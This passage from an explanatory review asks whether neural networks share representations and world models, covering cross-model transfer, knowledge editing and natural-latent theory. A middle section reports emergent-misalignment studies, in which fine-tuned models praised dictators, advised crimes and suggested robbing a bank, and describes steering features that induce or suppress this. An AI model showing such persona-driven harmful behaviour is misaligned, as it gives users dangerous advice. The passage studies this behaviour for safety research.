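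Rotated directions also worked in models that process images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text, and rotated it into the image encoder of Qwen3-VL. They then took a picture with a dog on each side and added the rotated direction to the encoder's representation of one half. Qwen3-VL reported an elephant on that side and a dog on the other. In similar tests with several objects and language models, the answer changed only on the edited side 92% of the time.

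Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, so its training could have produced the match. To rule this out, the researchers used 19 image classifiers trained without text. Directions transferred both ways in all 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model. Their effects were only 20–23% as strong as those of the receiving model's own directions, and about two thirds of the effect on classifiers also went to related classes. The classifiers had still learned categories that people chose and named. Vision models trained without categories, such as DINOv2, showed no such match, although their activations aligned with those of language models.

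Context also changes representations in similar ways across models. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) gave 23 language models about 1,000 words, each in a neutral sentence and in sentences that drew attention to, for example, how something looks or feels. Activations changed differently for each word, but the pattern of changes was similar across models. A model's similarity to the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated with its MMLU score (0.78) but not significantly with its size (0.31). *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among networks that learn to predict the same environment, though how far they converge depends on their architecture.

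### Do models learn the same features?

Two models could have similar geometry overall without any matching parts. In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues used the term "convergent learning" for the question of whether networks learn the same parts. According to Murphy and Brostow, early studies of networks trained from different random starting points found that single neurons rarely matched one to one, although groups of neurons covered similar directions. Later studies found exceptions, such as the "Rosetta Neurons" that Amil Dravid and colleagues identified in 2023, which respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting points and found that only a few percent of neurons were "universal", meaning that they responded consistently to the same text across models.

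If concepts are spread over many neurons, features from sparse autoencoders should match across models better than single neurons do. But the autoencoders also introduce differences. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that autoencoders trained on the same activations of one model, from different random starting points, learned only partly overlapping features. So when a feature is found in one model but not in another, the second model may still have it, and its autoencoder may have failed to learn it. To interpret a comparison between models, researchers need to know how well two autoencoders agree on the same model.

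Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, gave 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models and measured how similarly each model represented every pair. They then broke each model's table of similarities down into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might give high weights to animals, for example. They matched these dimensions between models, rather than thousands of features, and scored each one for how consistently it recurred, corrected for chance.

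The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model agreed at a median of 0.84, so even the most widespread dimensions reached only about two thirds of the agreement the method allows. People who looked at the top photographs for each dimension found no clear meaning in 78% of the least widespread dimensions, compared with 4% of the most widespread. About 80% of the most widespread dimensions grouped objects at least partly by concept, such as food or household items. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the agreement came from training.

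Differences in architecture, training objective, data, size and performance did not explain why some models had more of the widespread dimensions than others. The result for size is some evidence against the capacity argument, according to which larger models should have more in common. Most models had some of the most widespread dimensions and some of the least widespread. The dimensions specific to one model contributed about as much to its overall similarities as the widespread ones did, so they were not just noise. The models have a set of understandable concepts in common, but each also organises objects in ways that the others do not.

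### Agreement with each other and with the world

Even close agreement between models would not establish that they have found the structure of reality. Many models learn from similar collections of web text and images, which could make them alike even if those collections represent the world poorly. Agreement also depends on the items used to test the models. Bangachev and colleagues point out that a representation results from both a model and the data it receives, so the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully.

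*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the agreement may come from random or spurious correlations, because larger models and datasets offer more of them. It proposes, more modestly, that models converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their observations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but denies that they converge on reality. It argues that representations could not converge on the reality behind the data as Huh and colleagues describe it, because that reality is a probability distribution over events, not a representation.

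Separately trained models could agree because their data reflects human perception, as the example of colour shows. Huh and colleagues arranged colours based on which ones appear together in photographs, and colour words based on which ones appear together in text. Both arrangements were close to the one people perceive. But cameras record red, green and blue light to suit human eyes, and people choose the colour words, so the agreement could come from human vision rather than the physics of light.

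Models can also agree on a mistake. Photographs and descriptions usually present ancient Greek statues as white, although many were originally painted. An image model and a language model could both associate the statues with whiteness, but their agreement would not be evidence that the statues were originally white. Only evidence from outside the two datasets, such as traces of pigment, could reveal the error. Gurnee and Tegmark could check Llama-2's map against outside evidence by comparing its coordinates with an atlas. Tests that only compare one model's neighbours with another's cannot detect errors that both models share.

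## When one fact or behaviour is changed, does the change spread across tasks?

Researchers can test whether a model's tasks share one representation by changing something through one task and measuring the effect on the others. The change should spread to every task if they share a representation, and stay within the first task if each has its own. In Park's experiment with invented cities, what the network learned from angle questions spread to other tasks, but what it learned from distance questions did not.

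Whether a change spreads or stays local, the result can mislead. A change may reach other tasks only because training altered the model's general style. A model that learns to answer curtly will give shorter answers about medicine and chess, even if it uses no common knowledge for the two. A change may also stay local because of how researchers made it, even if the model's older facts rest on a common representation.

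### Editing one fact

Knowledge editing methods change a fact in a trained model without retraining all of it. One of the best known, ROME, makes a small change to the weights of an MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer about one subject. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued that an edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact, and they called these consequences ripple effects. For example, if an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the model should also place the Colosseum in France and name a different language for the city.

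The RippleEdits benchmark tests each edit in six ways. Three tests cover logical consequences and questions that combine two facts. For example, if an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, the model should name that sibling when asked about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. A fourth refers to the subject by another name. The last two check facts that should stay the same, such as who Prince's mother is.

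Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only test questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. On these questions, three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. In GPT-2, the edited model correctly answered 27–39% of questions about logical consequences and 14–39% of two-step questions. In a sample of failures by ROME, one of the three methods, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model kept the old answer only about a fifth of the time. Otherwise it gave a different wrong answer or said the answer was unknown, so edits often changed the answers to related questions without making them correct.

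Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", did better without changing any weights. On randomly chosen facts, LLaMA averaged 82.5% with this method and 48.7% with ROME.

Those models are now several generations old, but weight edits still have side effects in newer ones. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied 100 edits from RippleEdits to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Afterwards, the models answered only 41–65% of the questions about other facts that the edits should not have changed. The paper warns against comparing these scores closely, because each covers only the edits that worked, and the number that worked ranged from 18 to 99.

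Changing what a model knows seems to do the most damage to related facts. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for making a model forget a subject such as virology. Accuracy fell most on topics close to the target and less on distant ones. Each method had its own pattern of damage, which was nearly identical in four models, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) used the overlap between a model's representations of different facts to predict where an edit's side effects would appear. On average, its predictions correlated 62% more strongly with the observed effects than gradient-based predictions did. This is some evidence that side effects spread through overlapping representations.

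### How an edit can shatter a shared structure

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) constructed a set of facts in which every fact constrains others. They arranged 2,048 entities in a ring, in three random orders. Each relation names a neighbour, such as the entity two steps clockwise in the first order. A two-layer transformer learned to recall 94–99% of the facts, depending on the order. It also correctly answered 79–94% of questions that combined two relations in ways it had not seen, and its activations formed a ring in the right order.

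The researchers then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour. To measure the damage, they compared the table of distances between all the entities' activations before the edit, *D*₀, with the table after it, *D*₁:

*R* = ‖*D*₁ − *D*₀‖ / ‖*D*₀‖.

*R* is zero if every distance stays the same. The results below are for facts in a different order from the edited one, which the method was supposed to preserve:

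| Steps between the true and false neighbour | Distortion *R* | Change in recall | Change on combined relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | −1.9 points | −5.3 points |
| 2 | 20.84 | −66.7 points | −71.2 points |
| 3 | 25.32 | −75.5 points | −78.7 points |
| 4 | 27.28 | −75.4 points | −78.9 points |

Inserting one false fact could therefore destroy most of the network's knowledge. Edits that corrected the network's mistakes also lowered recall, by about 22 points on average. Among these edits, the loss of accuracy was strongly correlated with the amount of distortion (*r*² = 0.905).

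A shared representation is evidently not enough to make an edit spread correctly. The network had a shared structure that supported many facts, but ROME caused general damage to that structure instead of updating it with the consequences of the new fact. At a distance of three steps, the loss was about as large in the two unrelated orders as in the edited one.

Nishi and colleagues found a milder effect in Llama 3 8B, whose activations arrange the months in a ring. They made 36 edits that gave the model false answers about the order of the months. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring lost its shape and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

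### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Fine-tuning is a more common way to teach a model facts, but it can also leave those facts hard to use, as the reversal curse showed. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) taught Gemini 1.5 Flash facts about the invented celebrities from the original reversal study, either by fine-tuning or by putting the facts in its prompt. The model almost always chose the right name for a description when the whole training set was in its prompt, but almost never did after ordinary fine-tuning.

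Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write rephrasings and consequences of the training facts. When they added these to the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning worked about as well as putting the facts in the prompt. The gap between fine-tuning and prompting was also smaller in a richer invented world with 110 categories of animals and objects, where even ordinary fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the training data supported them. Both methods worked poorly when the training data gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else.

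Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, found a similar difference in open models that had to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy was substantially higher when the facts came from the prompt than when they came from pretraining, though in both cases it fell sharply as the number of steps grew.

A fact that fails to spread may still be inside the model. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts until they could recall at least 97% of them, but the models answered only 5–18% of questions that required chaining two facts. The researchers then copied a model's activation for the entity in the question from one layer to another while it answered. This added no outside information, but accuracy rose to 18–54%. These higher figures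 are upper limits because the researchers used the layers that worked best. The results suggest that fine-tuning can store a fact in layers where later steps cannot use it. Training the models to align the two layers nearly doubled Qwen2.5's accuracy on chained questions.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, found an even sharper separation in the small model Pythia-410M. They trained one copy on statements about invented capitals, and another on the same facts in five forms, including questions and dialogue. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all given as statements. Each copy could complete more than 99% of the new statements. When the prompt was a list item of the form "- Capital of X:", the first copy was right 0.0% of the time and the second 97.7%, though neither had been trained on that form.

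The second copy had learned a way to retrieve facts before it learned the new facts. Earlier training on currencies raised its accuracy on the list items to 90%, so this skill carried over from one subject to another. The first copy had the new facts too. When the researchers replaced its activation just before the answer with the one from the statement form, its accuracy on list items rose from zero to 96%. If they had tested only the first copy, they might have concluded that statements and lists use separate stores of facts.

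The method also matters for larger bodies of knowledge. *MedKIT* (2026) reports that how far new medical facts generalise depends mainly on the method used to add them, not on the underlying model. One method raised accuracy by 14 percentage points on questions about relations between facts, but did not improve accuracy on questions that required the model to combine or apply facts.

### A narrow lesson that changes many answers

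Some changes in behaviour spread much further. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for dictators and advice to commit crimes, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of harmful answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that Betley's group had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain it.

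In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on bad advice in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

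Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active, then added each one to the original model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect is normally active during the speech of morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It was more active in every misaligned model they examined, including those trained on code.

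One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen a character who gives such advice, and strengthen that character's other habits too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

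### Do separately fine-tuned models use the same direction?

In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a model on different kinds of harmful advice. For each copy, they took the difference between the average activations for misaligned and aligned answers, which gave a direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that most pairs of these directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. Removing a direction found in one copy also reduced misalignment in others.

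Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B identical answers, describing the speaker as reckless in one case and careful in the other. The resulting directions overlapped strongly across four subjects, including code. About 82% of what the subjects had in common lay outside a similar set of directions for writing style, so a change of style is a less likely explanation.

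Removing the common directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the common directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the model may have lost the ability to portray a bad adviser at all. Removing them from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

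Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether the same components are involved in misalignment across different models. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on medical, financial and sports advice. Three attention heads were among the five most important in every copy. Restoring the original outputs of each copy's top five heads cut misaligned answers from 39% to 23%, from 51% to 13% and from 42% to 11%. Outputs from the three common heads in one copy could also partly replace those in another. The final tests used only nine prompts. All three copies also came from the same base model, which makes matching components much more likely.

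### Where the common direction fails

Much of this evidence comes from the same three datasets, in which users ask for advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Li and colleagues therefore included other formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

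The misaligned disposition spread widely but unevenly, and format also had a large effect on behaviour. When the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average, though the content was the same. They also measured how far each test prompt was from the training prompts in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, more distant prompts drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73.

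These findings may be compatible with a shared persona feature. A difference between average activations includes everything that separates two sets of answers, even their format, whereas a sparse autoencoder may isolate one part of it. OpenAI also found that its code-trained model differed most from the others in both behaviour and active features. No one has yet shown that a single direction accounts for misalignment from every kind of training data.

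Surface features of the data can also distort the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the lengths were matched, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. OpenAI restored its model with 120 examples of secure code, and that result may need the same check. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast Betley's group found between insecure and educational code. In Qwen2.5-14B, the insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5–8.0%.

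Aligned training data can have a similar effect. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), models learned behaviour that was appropriate in one context and then applied it where it was inappropriate. On questions of gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. An evil persona is hardly needed to explain this, since a behaviour can spread simply because the model doesn't learn which contexts it is appropriate in.

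### Do dispositions spread more readily than facts?

Taken at face value, the results suggest that changes in behaviour spread across tasks more readily than changes in facts. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples of insecure code can change its answers about politics, while a model that has memorised a fact may be unable to use it in a slightly different question. One possible reason is that a disposition such as recklessness already exists in the model and affects many kinds of answer, so fine-tuning only has to strengthen it, whereas a new fact has to be connected to each operation that might use it. Jang and colleagues' experiment fits this account, because a general way of retrieving facts spread to new facts and even new subjects.

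However, the two sets of experiments use different standards. A question about a fact usually has one right answer, while many different harmful replies count as misalignment. A score of 6% would be a failure on RippleEdits, but it was a striking result for Betley's group. The amount of training also differs, from a single edit to 6,000 examples. Some changes to factual content do spread, as happened when "France" was swapped for "China" in Claude's activations.

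A fair comparison would use one model, one training method and the same number of examples for facts and dispositions, with equally varied wording. It would also measure spread on a common scale. If *b* is the score on an untrained task before the change, *a* the score afterwards, and *m* the score after training directly on that task, the spread is

(*a* − *b*) / (*m* − *b*).

For example, if harmful answers on a subject rise from 0% to 20%, and training on that subject directly would raise them to 80%, the spread is 0.25. The untrained tasks for facts and dispositions should be equally far from the training data in the original model's activations, and answer length and tone should match. To give a false fact a fair chance of spreading, researchers could train on many documents written as if it were true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that such documents work best when they are consistent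 with one another and state the fact directly, and that realism matters much less.

The most informative experiment would vary familiarity independently of whether the model is taught a fact or a disposition. Researchers could teach one familiar disposition, such as recklessness, and one arbitrary habit, such as preferring names that begin with a certain letter. They could also teach one fact that draws on familiar knowledge, such as that an invented person lives in France, and one fact about an invented country. If recklessness and the fact about France spread across tasks while the other two do not, then changes spread because they draw on something the model already represents in a widely used form, whether they are facts or dispositions.

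## What would a single model of all the sub-models require?

When a change made through one task reaches others, the tasks probably have something in common. A model of models would have to do more than pass on changes, and the idea is easier to test as a list of conditions. Suppose that each sub-model *i* has its own variables *v*ᵢ, such as the distance between two cities or the direction from one to the other. A model of models should then meet five conditions:

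1. The network's activations contain a common state *z* from which every sub-model's variables follow, so that *v*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ(*z*) for some simple function *g*ᵢ.
2. Translations between sub-models give the same result whichever route they take.
3. The sub-models use *z* to produce their answers.
4. New information changes *z* for all of them, whichever sub-model it came through.
5. When two sub-models disagree, the network detects the conflict and settles it.

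### Which tests bear on which conditions

Probes can test whether the variables follow from a common state *z* only if *z* is compact. Otherwise *z* could be a list of every sub-model's variables, with each *g*ᵢ selecting one part of the list, and any collection of unconnected sub-models would pass the test. A map of Park's 5,075 cities is a much better candidate, because about 10,000 coordinates determine the distances and directions between nearly 13 million pairs of cities.

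A researcher can fit translations between the representations a network uses for different tasks, then test whether direct and indirect translations agree. If *t*₁₂ translates sub-model 1's variables into sub-model 2's, then *t*₂₃(*t*₁₂(*v*₁)) should equal *t*₁₃(*v*₁) on new items. She has to fit each translation separately, because if she maps every representation into one common space, as Gabriel and colleagues did with five language models, the translations agree automatically and the test is uninformative.

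Interventions show whether sub-models use the state. In the France-to-China experiment, one edit changed the answers to several kinds of question. Li and colleagues call a world model "causally complete" if it determines the output entirely, and they doubt that anyone will find one in ChatGPT. A model of models would not have to determine the whole output, as long as it affected the relevant part of the answer in every domain.

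Researchers can use fine-tuning and knowledge editing to test whether new information reaches all the sub-models. Park's network seemed to have a common map, but it failed this test when it learned new cities through distance questions. A failure can also come from the method, as it did with the ROME edits.

Researchers don't yet have a good test of whether a network settles conflicts between its sub-models. They can count contradictions in its answers, but consistent answers may come from two accurate sub-models that never exchange information. They can also create a conflict by editing one representation, as in an experiment where an edit made Claude name French as the language of a Spanish passage. But if the edit comes after the layers that would have compared the two representations, the lack of a correction is weak evidence that the network doesn't settle conflicts.

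A better test would put both pieces of evidence in the input and have a known right answer. For example, precise distance measurements could place a new city 500 km east of Lagos, give or take 10 km, while rough compass bearings place it 900 km east, give or take 100 km. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error gives about 504 km. A network that combines the evidence correctly should use roughly that position for questions about both distance and bearing. A network with separate sub-models would keep using 900 km for bearings, and one that averaged the two estimates equally would use 700 km.

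### Why agreement between pairs is not enough

Researchers cannot establish that all the sub-models share a common state by comparing them two at a time. For example, if *A*, *B* and *C* are each yes or no, one sub-model could require *A* to differ from *B*, another *B* to differ from *C*, and a third *A* to differ from *C*. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three.

| *A* | *B* | *C* | *A* differs from *B* | *B* differs from *C* | *A* differs from *C* |
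|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The other four combinations swap yes and no throughout and give the same results. Any two requirements can hold together, but all three cannot, because at least two of the three variables must always match. So no state *z* can produce the variables of all three sub-models.

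Comparing sub-models in pairs would miss this conflict. Suppose each sub-model treats the two arrangements it allows as equally likely. Every variable then has an even chance of being yes in every sub-model that contains it, so any two sub-models agree about the variable they share. The conflict appears only when a researcher follows a loop. Going from *A* to *B* to *C* reverses the value twice, so *A* and *C* should match, but the sub-model that links *A* and *C* directly requires them to differ.

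If every pair of sub-models has a one-to-one translation, checking every group of three for conflicts is enough, because any longer loop can be divided into triangles. When sub-models overlap less, a longer loop can contain a conflict that no group of three reveals. For example, if five yes-or-no variables form a ring and each must differ from the next, any four of these requirements can be met together but not all five. The ring contains no triangles to check. Training may not reveal such a conflict either, since a network rarely has to answer every question in a loop at once.

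### The case for one world-model

Thane Ruthenis, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that an advanced AI system will have a world-model distinct from its plans and values, and that people could learn to read it. He expects two complex, specialised systems that work together to develop a channel with a stable format. An AI system's planner and its many learned habits would all need access to the same concepts, so the world-model should store those concepts in a consistent format. Someone who worked out that format could read the whole world-model at once, instead of one feature at a time.

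Ruthenis separately asks whether the world-model is a single thing or many small ones scattered through the system. His main argument for a single one is that almost everything can affect everything else. An AI that plays chess and argues with people can use unrelated models for the two tasks if the tasks never overlap. But if its opponent talks during the game, the opponent's moves may reveal how they think, and a heated argument may distract them from the board. The AI might start an argument to win the game. Because a planner can't know in advance which facts will matter, Ruthenis concludes that it needs access to all of them.

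The example shows that the two sub-models need to communicate, but they could do so without merging. The conversational sub-model could output a signal that the opponent seems distracted, and the chess sub-model could use this signal without any information about the argument.

Ruthenis acknowledges evidence against a single world-model in the language models of the time. After researchers used ROME, a model-editing method, to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome in a language model, the model described the tower as being in Rome but did not mention it when asked about Rome. Edits to facts about cheese did not carry over to particular kinds of cheese. He considers three explanations: the models have a unified world-model that nobody has detected, such a model becomes useful only in more capable systems, or training doesn't favour one. He thinks the truth is a mixture of the first two.

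In a later post, *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis also argues that the shortest complete description of the world would state each regularity only once, with higher-level variables holding whatever the lower-level ones have in common. A powerful enough compression method should therefore discover an organised hierarchy, which would be close to a model of models. But ordinary training does not always find the shortest description, as Howe and Wingate's duplicated vocabularies showed.

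A commenter on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4*, from the same series, questions whether the shortest description would contain higher-level concepts. If the basic laws of physics are very simple, those laws and the initial conditions determine everything that happens, so adding trees or markets would not shorten the description. The commenter suggests that the argument might still work if noise constantly enters the universe, because high-level patterns survive noise better.

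### Why different learners might find the same variables

According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, very different minds will arrive at roughly the same concepts because the physical world makes certain summaries useful. His standard example, in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, the only information that still helps an observer predict the gas, whether the observer is a person or a superintelligence, is its total energy, volume and number of molecules.

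Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, express the idea mathematically. A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the detailed states of two separate portions of the gas, and let *Λ* be its temperature. A natural latent meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once a learner knows *Λ*, neither part gives any further information about the other, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *Λ*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *Λ*) *P*(*X*₂ | *Λ*).
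- **Redundancy:** either part is enough to work out *Λ*, so *Λ* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Bob's latent must account for everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ reveal about each other. If Alice can work out her latent from either part alone, the two parts share that information, so Bob's latent must determine hers. For the converse, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob could choose. Bob could choose *X*₁ or *X*₂, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so each part must be enough to determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

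The theorem allows for real cases, which meet its conditions only approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The same side usually comes up more often in both batches. A person who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

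The same reasoning suggests which variables the sub-models of one network might share. If one sub-model models *X*₁ and another models *X*₂, a natural latent contains everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ reveal about each other, and both sub-models can compute it. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent such variables, because they are the smallest summaries that contain this information.

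This falls short of a model of models, partly because many related things have no natural latent. The heights of a mother and her daughter are correlated, for example, but neither height is enough to infer the genes and circumstances that connect them. A natural latent also belongs to particular parts of the world, so a network could have thousands of them, each shared by a few sub-models, with no compact state behind them all.

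The conditions also don't determine a format. Wentworth acknowledges that natural latents explain much more about which information a system has to pass around than about how to represent it. Two sub-models could both compute the temperature but encode it in different directions. The theorem guarantees that a translation between the two encodings exists, but the network may never perform it.

### What competent behaviour implies

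*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses what an agent can do to argue that it has a world model. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always sees the current state, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

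The researchers prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent would act for different goals can estimate the probability *P* of any transition between states, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent that can handle 51 sub-goals and 0.05 for one that can handle 201.

The method gives the agent choices between incompatible goals. As a simplified example, suppose an action works 70% of the time and the agent will try it 100 times. The agent must choose whether to aim for more than *k* successes or for *k* or fewer. A competent agent chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is low and switches when *k* reaches about 70, so the switching point gives an estimate of the probability.

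In experiments with 20 states and five actions, a version of this method worked well even for agents that failed completely at some goals. However, Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that cannot see the whole state, agents that act partly at random, and less general agents.

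The theorem does not show that an agent stores its model in one place or in one format. The method uses the agent's choices but not its activations, so two agents that make the same choices yield the same model, even if one relies on a single map and the other on a separate mechanism for every region or an enormous lookup table. The method also estimates each transition separately, so the person who applies it, not the agent, combines the results into one model.

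Richens and colleagues claim that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but they don't claim that the agent uses that model to plan. They also set out to recover how the environment works rather than how the agent represents it. An agent that worked from a lookup table would not have a world model by Li and colleagues' definition.

The theorem limits how much a competent agent's sub-models can contradict one another. If two sub-models handled different sets of goals, and each set revealed the same probability to within 0.05 of its true value, the two estimates could differ by at most 0.10. The limit is less useful for rare events. For an event with a 1% probability, the agent with 201 sub-goals has a maximum error of about one percentage point, so one sub-model could treat the event as impossible and another as twice as likely as it is.

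Sub-models can agree simply because each is accurate, just as two good atlases agree about Lima even if their publishers never exchanged data. To tell whether sub-models share a common state, researchers have to examine the network's mistakes. If it gives wrong distances and wrong directions for a city, and both errors fit a position 200 km too far east, the two tasks probably rely on the same state. Independent sub-models would be unlikely to make matching mistakes unless they had learned from the same faulty data.

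### Messy models and a patchwork of physics

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis argues that human world-models disprove the objection that advanced world-models are inherently messy. A body or an economy is too complex to hold in mind at once, but people can understand it by dividing it into parts and learning how the parts fit together. He thinks this works because the world itself has that structure.

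Some commenters on Ruthenis's posts doubt that a system's concepts would be so orderly. One, responding to *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, points out that a world-model can contain many ways of dividing up the same situation, so it could hold several rough versions of one human concept and leave out others, depending on its training. Ruthenis similarly notes that people can be grouped by country, profession or political movement, and that nobody could derive the concept of a mathematician from groups based on country. A common state could still support all three groupings if it recorded each person's country, profession and politics. But it would have to be more detailed than any one of them, and a network may not have room for that.

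Another commenter argues that an AI capable of doing science would need several world-models that disagree, and would update its confidence in each as evidence came in. Someone replied that this is better described as one world-model with several candidate structures for some part of it. Either way, the condition about conflicts should let a network leave a disagreement unresolved for now, as long as it represents the possibilities as alternatives. It does not do this if two sub-models assume different possibilities and nothing in the network represents the conflict.

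In *An Ontology of Representations* (2026), a writer named Margot raises the deeper objection that physics itself is a patchwork of theories for different scales. Quantum mechanics, classical mechanics and general relativity each work within their own range, and physicists have no single description from which all the others follow. The theories also don't always turn smoothly into one another. Ray optics, which treats light as travelling in lines, predicts infinite brightness where the rays bunch together, as in the bright curve at the bottom of a cup. Wave optics gives a finite brightness and adds fine fringes, but physicists need special approximations to extract the pattern.

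Margot argues that a network trained on data from every scale might therefore learn a patchwork too. She thinks even the gas example depends partly on the observer, because a gas's entropy depends on how finely physicists choose to divide up its possible states. She accepts that current models have similar representations, but attributes this to their training on records people made at a human scale.

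A commenter on the essay thinks both sides are partly wrong. What the commenter's network learned did not transfer to new text when it could memorise its training text, but the same kind of network, given too much text to memorise, learned concepts that also applied to novels it had never seen. This informal report fits the idea that learners unify what they know only when they have to, but it covers one architecture and doesn't test whether the concepts form a single model.

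The physics objection is stronger against a single vocabulary than against a single model of models. Sub-models for different scales can coexist if the network also represents where each one applies. At the bright curve in the cup, for example, it should use wave optics instead of ray optics. That rule belongs to neither theory, so the network would need to store some knowledge about its own sub-models. In practice, it might need little of this knowledge. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's world model need not capture every aspect of its environment, and a network that works with everyday text and photographs may rarely encounter cases where physical theories make conflicting predictions.

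### A common format without a common model

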